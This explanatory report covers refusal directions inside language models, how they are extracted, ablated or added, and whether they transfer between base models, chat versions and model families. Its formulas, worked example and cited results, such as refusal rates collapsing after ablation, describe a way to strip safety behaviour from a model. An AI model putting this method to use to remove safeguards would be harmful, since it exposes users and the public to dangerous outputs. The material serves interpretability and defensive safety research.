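# Transfer of Refusal Directions Across Languages, Model Versions and Base Models

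## What is a refusal direction, and how is its transfer tested?

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that largely controls whether the model declines a request. Researchers find one by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then change the activations along that direction and count how many refusals disappear or appear. Each refusal direction comes from one model at one stage of training, usually from English prompts. Transfer is the question of whether the direction still works in another model, at a later stage of training or in another language. It matters to defenders, who build monitors and controls on such directions, and to anyone estimating how long an attack on one version of a model stays useful.

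Chat assistants are trained in two stages. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model often continues a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests. The second stage, post-training, consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The result is called a chat model, or in some papers an "instruct" model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point during training.

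Most of these models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer has a vector called the residual stream, which contains several thousand numbers in a typical open model. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. The dot product of an activation (the residual stream's value at some layer and position) with a direction is a single number, the activation's component along that direction.

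### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, and averaged within each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference-in-means vector:

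r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂.

Each layer and token position yields its own r, so a model has many candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared them on a small validation set and kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most, among those that produced refusals when added and hardly changed the model's output on harmless requests when removed. The chosen layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama 2 70B (layer 21 of 80) to just over three quarters in Qwen 72B (layer 62 of 80). They say that the method relies on heuristics and is probably not optimal, and they present the paper as an existence proof. Two groups can therefore extract somewhat different refusal directions from the same model.

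When the chosen direction was removed, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B met with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The share of its answers that Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the physical benefits of yoga, and its refusal described yoga as potentially dangerous. Removing the direction lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where all 13 models lost accuracy.

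These figures depend on the test conditions. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, removing the same direction from Llama 2 7B gave an attack success rate of 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, again with the same direction removed, the rates were 79.2% and 74.8%. Someone who compared an old and a new version of a model under different system prompts could easily mistake a gap as large as Llama 2 7B's for failed transfer.

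It is less clear what the direction represents than what it does. The extraction step sorts requests by whether they are harmful, and refusal is considered only in the later selection step. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name, and they give the same caveat in their earlier blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. A model could represent harm along this direction without refusing anything, and an appendix to their paper reports signs of this in base models. The claim that a single direction mediates refusal is also in question, since Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control refusal in one model.

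### Ablation and addition

Researchers probe a direction with two operations on the residual stream. Ablation removes the component of an activation x that lies along r̂:

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The product r̂ᵀx is the component along r̂, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x. Addition pushes the activation along the direction instead:

x' = x + αr

Here α sets how much of r is added. Any vector added in this way to change behaviour is a steering vector. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, but added r only at the layer it came from, with α = 1.

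A residual stream with just two numbers shows what the operations do. Suppose that the average activation is (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Take x = (5, 5), the harmful average itself. Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so ablation gives

x' = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

and the component of x' along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The harmless average (2, 1) has a component of 2, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. The two averages now coincide. Addition with α = 1 works on the harmless average alone and moves it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), exactly where the harmful average used to be.

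Ablation therefore tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, and addition tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much either result proves about how the model normally works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the same two formulas only to test a direction's "representational relevance" and does not claim to establish causal mediation.

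Any large enough disturbance will also change what a model writes, so a careful experiment includes a control. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studied how models respond to disclosures of suicidal thoughts, used a random direction of the same size as the refusal direction. Only the part of an effect that exceeds the random direction's effect counts as evidence about refusal.

### Three tests of transfer

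Suppose a direction comes from model A, and model B is a later checkpoint, a base model or a separately trained model. For transfer across languages, A and B are the same model prompted in two languages. Papers use the word "transfer" for at least three different measurements, often without distinguishing them.

The cosine test needs the least computation. Researchers extract a direction from each model and compute the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular in a space with this many dimensions. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, put their typical cosine at about 0.02 for a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 is ten times that level, which is good evidence that the directions have something in common, but not that one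 can replace the other.

The cosine must also be taken between refusal directions, not raw activations, because activations in two languages or two checkpoints may have a cosine of 0.99 even if their refusal directions are completely different. *COSMIC* (2025) reports that in many of the layers where a refusal direction steered the model well, the average harmful and harmless activations were almost parallel. As a made-up example, the vectors (100, 0) and (100, 3) have a cosine above 0.999, but their difference, (0, 3), is perpendicular to the first.

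In the readout test, researchers run model B on harmful and harmless requests and check whether its activations differ along A's direction. They may report the gap between the group averages, or the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation). The test doesn't measure whether B refuses, so a model that complies with every request can still pass it.

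In the intervention test, researchers ablate or add A's direction inside model B and count refusals. This is the only one of the three tests that measures behaviour, and interpreting its result requires the most comparisons: B's refusal rate without intervention, the effect of B's own direction, and the effect of a random direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) provide all of these in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They used a fitted linear map to transfer a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture. Falcon-Mamba gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of harmful prompts without intervention, 36.5% after they removed the transferred direction, 41.5% after they removed the model's own direction, and 9.0% after they removed a random direction sent through the same map.

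The same paper's result for RWKV-6, a recurrent model, is less clear and shows why the random control is needed. Removing the borrowed direction raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction raised it to 32.3%. More than half of the apparent transfer therefore came from disturbing the model, not from removing the borrowed direction in particular.

### Why the tests can disagree

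A direction can be excellent for reading a property but poor for changing it. Difference-in-means ignores how widely the activations scatter within each group, while the best direction for reading avoids axes with a lot of scatter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two kinds of direction in three chat models. For truthfulness and positive sentiment, the best reading directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference-in-means vector. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best reading directions shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as difference-in-means did, at equal disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

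Galeone and colleagues found a starker result in Gemma 2 2B. A difference-in-means direction perfectly separated questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones. Adding it was meant to reduce fabricated answers but increased them. Both papers study properties other than harmfulness, and most of the second paper's experiments used a single small model, so they bear on refusal only by analogy. Bosco and Srinivasan provide the closest direct evidence. In Falcon-Mamba, one internal quantity separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, but holding it constant did not change refusal.

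The cosine test and the intervention test can also give different results, and the two formulas above are enough to show why. The calculation below is original to this report.

Let r̂ be model B's own refusal direction, b̂ the borrowed one, both of length one, and c the cosine between them. Take an activation that lies entirely along the true direction, x = a·r̂. Its component along b̂ is a·c, so ablating b̂ gives

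x' = a·r̂ − a·c·b̂

The dot product of the ablated activation with r̂ measures how much of the true direction remains. Since r̂ and b̂ have a dot product of c, it equals a − a·c², or a(1 − c²). Ablation with a borrowed direction therefore leaves a share 1 − c² in place, and because c is squared, that share grows quickly as the cosine falls.

Adding α·b̂, by contrast, moves the activation by α·c along the true direction, so an experimenter can make up for a small c with a large α. But it also moves the activation by α√(1 − c²) at right angles to the true direction, which does nothing for refusal and may damage the output.

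| Cosine of borrowed and true direction | Share of the true direction left after ablating the borrowed one | Strength at which adding the borrowed one matches the true one | Sideways push at that strength, relative to the intended push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.1 times | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.2 | 96% | 5 times | 4.9 times |

If a borrowed direction has a cosine of 0.5 with model B's own refusal direction, ablating it removes only a quarter of what it should, though adding it at double strength may still work well. One group could therefore report that a direction transfers and another that it fails, each on sound data, because one added the direction and the other ablated it. A failed ablation with a borrowed direction is also weak evidence that model B lacks a refusal direction, since B may have one that only partly aligns with the borrowed one.

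*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) provides a rough check on this within a single model, Gemma 2 9B. It extracted one direction from harmful requests and another from questions about the model itself, and found a cosine of 0.252 between them. By the calculation above, ablating either direction should leave about 94% of the other. Consistent with this, each ablation mainly reduced its own type of refusal.

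The simple calculation ignores the activation's components in directions other than r̂, which can also change the result. If u is the activation's component along the part of b̂ that is perpendicular to r̂, the component along r̂ after ablation is a(1 − c²) − c√(1 − c²)·u, which can be well above or below a(1 − c²). In the two-number example, ablating b̂ = (1, 0), whose cosine with r̂ is 0.6, moves the harmful average from (5, 5) to (0, 5). Its component along r̂ falls from 7 to 4, leaving 57% rather than the 64% given by the formula without u. The gap between the harmful and harmless averages lies along r by definition, so it has no u term and shrinks from 5 to 3.2, which is exactly 64%.

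Later layers can write the true direction back into the residual stream after an ablation. Even if the experimenter ablates the borrowed direction at every layer, each new contribution along the true direction loses only the share c². Ablation can also weaken a direction more than the formula predicts. Wollschläger and colleagues constructed a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, so by the formula ablating either should leave 100% of the other. In practice, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, so a cosine of zero at one layer does not guarantee independence across the whole model.

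Finally, refusal is close to a yes-or-no outcome. If a model refuses once the component passes some threshold, reducing the component by a quarter might not change its response to blatant requests but might make it comply with every borderline request it used to refuse. The shares in the table are amounts of a direction, and no fixed rule converts them into refusal rates.

### Four meanings of "the next version"

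A developer can make a new version of a model by at least four processes, which preserve different amounts of the old model's internal geometry. The version number gives little indication of which process the developer used.

The lightest change between model versions is to add an adapter, a small set of trained weights, while keeping the original weights fixed. The usual form is the low-rank adapter (LoRA). The original layers still read and write the residual stream in the same coordinates, so an old direction can be used in the new version without conversion. But the adapter can change the model's behaviour. In a comparison experiment, Arditi and colleagues trained a LoRA that cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 0%.

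A developer may instead continue fine-tuning the same weights, which can change every layer. The resulting change in the refusal direction is called drift. There is some reason to expect drift to be modest, because a footnote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* cites research suggesting that fine-tuning changes a model's weights rather little and mostly refines existing circuitry. This general expectation leaves open how much drift accumulates over many rounds of updates.

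A new chat model can also be made by repeating post-training on the same base model, rather than by training the old chat model further. The old and new chat models share the base model's coordinates, so it makes sense to compare their refusal directions directly. Their similarity should depend on how much of the refusal direction the base model already contained and how much each round of post-training added.

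A new pretraining run starts from new random weights, and because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, the resulting base model need not share them with an earlier one. If every vector that the layers write were rotated, then rotated back whenever a layer reads, the model's output would be identical apart from some details of normalisation, but its refusal direction could end up at any angle to the old one. A cosine near zero between two separately trained models is therefore compatible with the same mechanism in both. The two residual streams may also have different numbers of dimensions, and then the cosine cannot be computed.

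Researchers get around this by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's on ordinary text. Sadeghi and Becker did so for every pairing of their three models. Directions for reading truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance when mapped to another model. Mapped difference-in-means steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the reading directions did. The map may cause some of that loss, since it fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

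## Do base models already represent refusal?

Two chat models built on the same base model are more likely to share a refusal direction if the base model already contained it. Researchers disagree about whether base models do, partly because "contain" can mean several things. A base model's activations along the direction may differ between harmful and harmless requests without affecting what the model writes. A base model may also refuse some requests, and those refusals may or may not depend on the direction.

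### Separation in base-model activations

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues tested whether post-training builds the refusal direction from scratch or uses a representation the base model already has. They ran samples of 128 harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models. They added a newline to the end of each instruction and recorded the activations at that newline in every layer. They computed the cosine similarity between each activation and the corresponding chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation exists before safety training, which then repurposes it for refusal.

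This test reads out a chat model's direction in its base model. Arditi and colleagues did not ablate or add the direction there. They also state that base models do not refuse harmful requests, so by their account there was no refusal for the direction to control.

Harmful and harmless instructions are also fairly easy to separate, because in the usual datasets they differ in topic and vocabulary, and a model that predicts text well has to represent both. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. Tsatsos trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read one layer's activations) on four base models, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. When he applied the probes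 unchanged to the chat model and to a reasoning model trained from the same base, their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

What those probes detect therefore exists in the base model and survives post-training, but part of it is the wording of the prompt. On XSTest, the probes beat a classifier given only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that isn't matched to the wording of harmful requests, so alarming vocabulary probably explains part of the separation they saw.

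### Refusals in three base models

Several base models refuse harmful requests, contrary to the claim that base models do not refuse. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version was Vicuna 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply refusing everything.

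Kissane and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it starts with a common refusal phrase. They expect this method to miss some refusals, especially from base models, which word their answers more freely, and they also checked outputs by hand. They also had to choose prompt formats, because base models have no chat template of their own. The Qwen base model worked well with the Qwen chat template. The Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they changed the template slightly and labelled the answering side "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they kept plain user and assistant labels but dropped Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, so that the base model could not pick up the behaviour from it.

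They then used 32 pairs of instructions to extract a difference-in-means direction from each base model and each chat model. Adding a direction inside the base models, at a strength they tuned, raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and made the models refuse harmless instructions. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Both interventions worked with the direction from the chat model.

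The ablation result is much stronger evidence than the appendix by Arditi and colleagues. It comes from an intervention that transfers backward, from a later checkpoint to an earlier one, and it suggests that refusals in these two base models depend on something very close to what the chat models use. Kissane and colleagues infer that post-training strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already has. However, they don't describe a comparison with a random direction, so general disruption to the model may account for part of either effect.

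### The exception: LLaMA 1 7B

In LLaMA 1 7B, by contrast, ablation did not stop the base model's refusals, although adding a refusal direction made it refuse more. Without intervention, it refused about half of the harmful requests, much like the average of the three. In Vicuna, ablating Vicuna's own direction worked, but ablating the direction from the LLaMA 1 base model did not. Kissane and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training gave Vicuna additional or different refusal mechanisms.

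The two models' refusals also differed in style, with Vicuna's long and moralising and the base model's short and blunt. When Kissane and colleagues added the base model's direction, the model often claimed that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which they call an "incompetent refusal". A scorer that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" counts this as a refusal, even though the model is claiming inability rather than objecting to the request.

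Ablation needs a much closer match between two directions than addition does, so partial overlap could explain why ablation failed in Vicuna, but it cannot explain the failure in the base model, where a direction extracted from the model's own activations was available.

Kissane and colleagues offer three possible reasons for that failure. Refusal in LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction. There may be a separate direction for claimed incapacity, and finding it would require other prompts or another method. Or the model may be too weak to give a clear result, since it sometimes only repeats the instruction. However, general confusion can't fully explain the refusals. If the three base models refused 3% of harmless requests on average, LLaMA 1 refused at most about a tenth of them, compared with half of the harmful ones. Its refusals therefore depended on harmfulness in some way, even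 though ablating one direction did not remove them.

### Did base models learn refusal from chatbots?

One objection is that recent "base models" were trained on a lot of chatbot output. ChatGPT's refusals have been widespread on the web since late 2022, and developers now pretrain on far more than scraped web text. According to its technical report, Qwen2, the generation after the Qwen model that Kissane and colleagues tested, was pretrained on data that included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of their pretraining data. In the discussion under the post, Kissane and colleagues accepted that the limited transparency about Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 was a limitation of their work.

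LLaMA 1 is important to the argument because all the web text in its training data dates from before November 2022. Other sources, such as books and code, make up less than 10% of the mixture. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also cite correspondence in which another group reported that the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022, refuses too.

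A later test used an even older model, Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection published in 2020. With plain user and assistant labels, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt, it refused 100%, and many of those refusals were again claims that it was unable to help. A base model can therefore refuse without having been trained on chatbot text. People online often answer requests with "sorry, I can't help with that", and a text predictor can learn the pattern from those replies.

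The jump from 13% to 100% also shows that a single refusal rate is weak evidence about a base model. The model continues the text it is given, and if that text contains a polite assistant, the assistant is likely to decline a harmful request. Changing the prompt changes which continuation is likely. Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact rates. They give no refusal rate for Pythia on harmless requests under the longer prompt, so the 100% may partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

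Newer evidence suggests, however, that training data makes a large difference. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) gave 200 harmful requests directly to three base models. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests safety-related pretraining data as a possible cause. By contrast, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in the base checkpoint of OLMo, an open model family, and almost no effect from ablation.

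*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes closest to a direct experiment because it trained its own base models from scratch. Adding passages of safety reflection to the pretraining text cut the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second variant, before any fine-tuning. So pretraining text alone can make a base model safer, but the study measured attack success, not whether the models refused through a particular direction.

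The objection therefore doesn't undermine the claim that base models can refuse without having been trained on chatbot text, but it does weaken the stronger claim about a shared direction. Ablation worked in Qwen and Gemma, which may have been trained on chatbot text, and failed in the third model, which certainly wasn't. Three models are too few to separate the effect of training data from that of age or capability.

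### Old features, new triggers

Another way to look for refusal in a base model is to break its activations into smaller parts and follow those parts through post-training. Sparse autoencoders do the first half of this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each vector is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as Python code. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used, the computation for an activation x is

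z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then adds up the chosen features' vectors in proportion to their scores to give the reconstruction x̂. The b terms are learned offsets, and training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

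They trained these dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and used them to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models. The unexplained variance rose by only 7% to 8%, mostly because the text changed from web pages to conversations, not because the model changed. It should have risen more if post-training had added many new concepts. The Qwen dictionaries worked almost as well on the chat models as on the base models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversation data in Qwen's pretraining. However, Tsatsos describes an earlier study in which such transfer worked well for Mistral 7B but poorly for the first Gemma 2B.

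The same features were active on different tokens in the base and chat models. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the two models' activations diverged (a cosine similarity below 0.9) and compared the active features. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that post-training keeps the dictionary of features but changes when they are active.

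For refusal, they studied Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more active each was on harmful than on harmless instructions, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. They then used the top 64 features from each ranking to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested both approximations in the chat model.

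| | Features ranked in the chat model | Features ranked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the chat model's refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of answers to harmful requests rated safe after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusal rate on harmless requests after addition | about 50% | below 5% |

Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both rankings. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model refuses using features that the base model already had but did not activate on harmful requests. On this account, the base model already has the parts of the refusal direction.

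A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length, so post-training could have created much of the rest. Ablating that approximation still worked as well as ablating the true direction, so the cosine again underestimates the effect on behaviour. Galichin and colleagues cite other researchers who trained a joint dictionary on the base and chat models and found features specific to the chat model, including some for apologies.

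The two rankings also come from different positions in the prompt. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a newline after a bare instruction. Kissane and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 9B base model refused when given a prompt that included an assistant. The missing features might become active in the 2B base model too with such a prompt, but neither group tested this.

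### Recognising harm and refusing

The position in the prompt matters because chat models seem to handle harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template that follows it, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Without the template tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9%, and Llama 2's and Qwen2's rates fell by about 15 to 17 points.

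One experiment separated harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last instruction token, activations grouped by harmfulness. Accepted harmful instructions were close to other harmful instructions, and refused harmless instructions were close to other harmless ones. At the last template token, which comes later, activations grouped by refusal, with accepted harmful instructions close to other accepted instructions and refused harmless instructions close to other refused ones.

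Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

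They then designed a task where the two directions should have opposite effects. They gave the model a harmless instruction, then asked whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the instruction had become harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They added the refusal direction at all tokens but the harmfulness direction only at those before the question, so the comparison is not perfectly even. The refusal direction had little effect when they added it only at the instruction.

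Arditi and colleagues measured base models at a newline directly after the instruction, before any template and close to where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness. Much of the separation they found between harmful and harmless instructions may therefore come from recognising harm. But if the harmfulness and refusal directions are as far apart as in Llama 2, harmfulness alone would produce only a weak separation along the refusal direction, about a tenth of the full gap. Either the directions overlap more in the models that Arditi and colleagues used, or those base models already represented something about refusal as well. Zhao and colleagues tested only chat models and left tracking the two representations through training to future work.

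Weng, He and colleagues (2026) make part of that comparison in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured how well a probe could read harmfulness, and separately how far each layer's output pushed the model towards words typical of refusal. The probe could already read harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this. In all 18 pairs, post-training increased the MLPs' push towards refusal on harmful requests, relative to harmless ones. MLPs are the part of each layer that processes every token position separately.

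In the base models, the MLPs favoured refusal words only slightly more than matched sets of control words, by a ratio of 1.10, compared with 4.20 in the chat models. The base and chat measurements came from different prompt positions, but when Weng and colleagues rechecked six pairs with identical inputs, the push towards refusal still increased from base to chat in all six. The base ratio may be somewhat too low, because a word list misses some of the blunt or confused refusals that base models produce.

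A direction that represents harmfulness is therefore likely to exist in the base model and in every chat model built on it. It is less certain that control over refusal also comes from the base model. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the base model already had this control, since the chat model's direction controlled the base model's own refusals. In LLaMA 1, however, much of it seems to have come from post-training.

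## How does post-training change the refusal direction?

Post-training may alter a refusal direction that a base model already has. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, concluded that it changes the direction so much that the base model's version has little effect in the chat model. But Kissane and colleagues used directions from two chat models to stop the corresponding base models from refusing. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns forward transfer (base to chat) and the second backward transfer (chat to base).

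### Truthfulness as a comparison

Du and colleagues worked mainly with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's chat model (Instruct), and Tulu 3 SFT, an open model another group made by supervised fine-tuning the same base. In each model they computed a truthfulness direction, the difference between the mean activations on simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. The three directions had high cosine similarity. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own direction did, with gaps of less than 4 percentage points.

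The base direction also worked in interventions. Du and colleagues measured the normalised effect, which is the share of the remaining room for change that an intervention uses up. For false statements, let P be the average probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false", and P' the same quantity after the intervention:

normalised effect = (P' − P) / (1 − P)

P cannot exceed 1, so a complete change gives an effect of 1. In the Instruct model, the model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on any one set of statements.

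The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues extracted each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, using the layer and token position that worked best. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two models' directions. The researchers then ablated directions on 100 harmful requests, added them on 100 harmless ones, and counted the answers that began with a refusal phrase.

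| Model | Requests and intervention | Refusal rate without intervention | With its own direction | With the SFT model's direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Harmful, ablation | 0.21 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Base | Harmless, addition | 0.01 | 0.59 | – | – |
| SFT | Harmful, ablation | 0.99 | 0.79 | – | 0.99 |
| SFT | Harmless, addition | 0.01 | 1.00 | – | 0.85 |
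| Instruct | Harmful, ablation | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Instruct | Harmless, addition | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Ablating the Instruct model's own refusal direction removes almost all of its refusals, while ablating the base model's direction removes almost none. Adding the base direction to the Instruct model also has little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited.

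### How much the Llama results show

The direction extracted from Llama 3.1's base model has little effect even in that model, where ablating it lowers refusals from 21 to 17 out of 100 requests. We therefore can't conclude from its failure in the Instruct model that post-training moved a working direction. The base model may not have a single refusal direction, or the extraction may have missed it.

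The SFT model has a similar problem. Ablating its own direction only lowers its refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.79, so even a perfectly transferred direction might remove no more than 20 refusals per 100 prompts. The base direction removed none, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't transfer.

Adding the base model's vector to the SFT model does work, however. It raises the refusal rate on harmless requests to 0.85, more than the same vector achieves in the base model. Du and colleagues call this case abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model is especially prone to refusing, and that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But Tulu 3 SFT and Meta's Instruct model come from separate post-training runs with different data, so DPO is only one of many differences between them. Du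 and colleagues also report no random-direction control. If the SFT model refuses easily, adding a random vector could also account for part of the 0.85.

The 0.36 figure is the most useful one for comparing separately post-trained versions of one base model. Ablating the SFT model's direction in the Instruct model removed 62 refusals in 100, about 64% of what ablating the Instruct model's own direction removed. Ablating the same SFT direction in the SFT model removed only 20 in 100. The effect of an ablation therefore depends heavily on how much the ablated model relies on one direction, as well as on how well the two directions match.

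Du and colleagues also extracted the truthfulness and refusal directions differently, which makes the two harder to compare. For truthfulness, they used the same statements, the same layer and the last token in all three models. For refusal, they used layer 11 throughout, but the best token position was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. The prompt formats differed too. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal appear at different positions, so a change of position could lower the cosine similarity considerably. It would not necessarily prevent transfer, though, since the SFT and Instruct directions also come from different positions and the SFT direction still worked fairly well in the Instruct model.

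### A counterexample in Qwen

Du and colleagues repeated the forward test in the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that the base direction failed in both, but their figures for Qwen do not fit that description.

| Chat model and intervention | Refusal rate without intervention | With its own direction | With the base direction | Share of own direction's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
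| Qwen, harmful, ablation | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 89% |
| Qwen, harmless, addition | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 37% |
| Gemma, harmful, ablation | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 11% |
| Gemma, harmless, addition | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 10% |

In Qwen, ablating the base direction removed most refusals, but adding it had a much weaker effect. The length of the vector may explain the difference. Length doesn't affect ablation, because the formula divides it out, but it does affect addition, and Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length. A base vector that points the right way but is too short would therefore have a strong effect when ablated and a weak one when added. Du and colleagues did not report the lengths or try larger strengths.

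The Gemma result is better evidence for their conclusion because the base and chat directions came from the same layer and position, counted from the end of the prompt. The base direction still had only about a tenth of the effect of the chat direction.

### Why backward transfer can work when forward transfer fails

Qwen and Gemma are also the two families in which Kissane and colleagues' backward ablation worked. Du and colleagues cite that result to support the backward half of their claim and report no backward test of their own. Together, the two studies indicate that ablation transfers in both directions in Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but only backward in Gemma 2 9B.

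Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain Gemma's asymmetry. By the 1 − c² calculation, ablating either direction should leave the same share of the other. The cause must be a difference between the two models or between the two experiments.

One possible explanation is that the models differ in how firmly they refuse. A base model that refuses only some harmful requests may be close to the threshold for refusing, so removing part of the signal could be enough to stop it from refusing. A chat model that refuses nearly all of them may be far enough above the threshold to keep refusing after the same removal. This fits the results, but neither study measured how far each request lies from the threshold, which a test would require.

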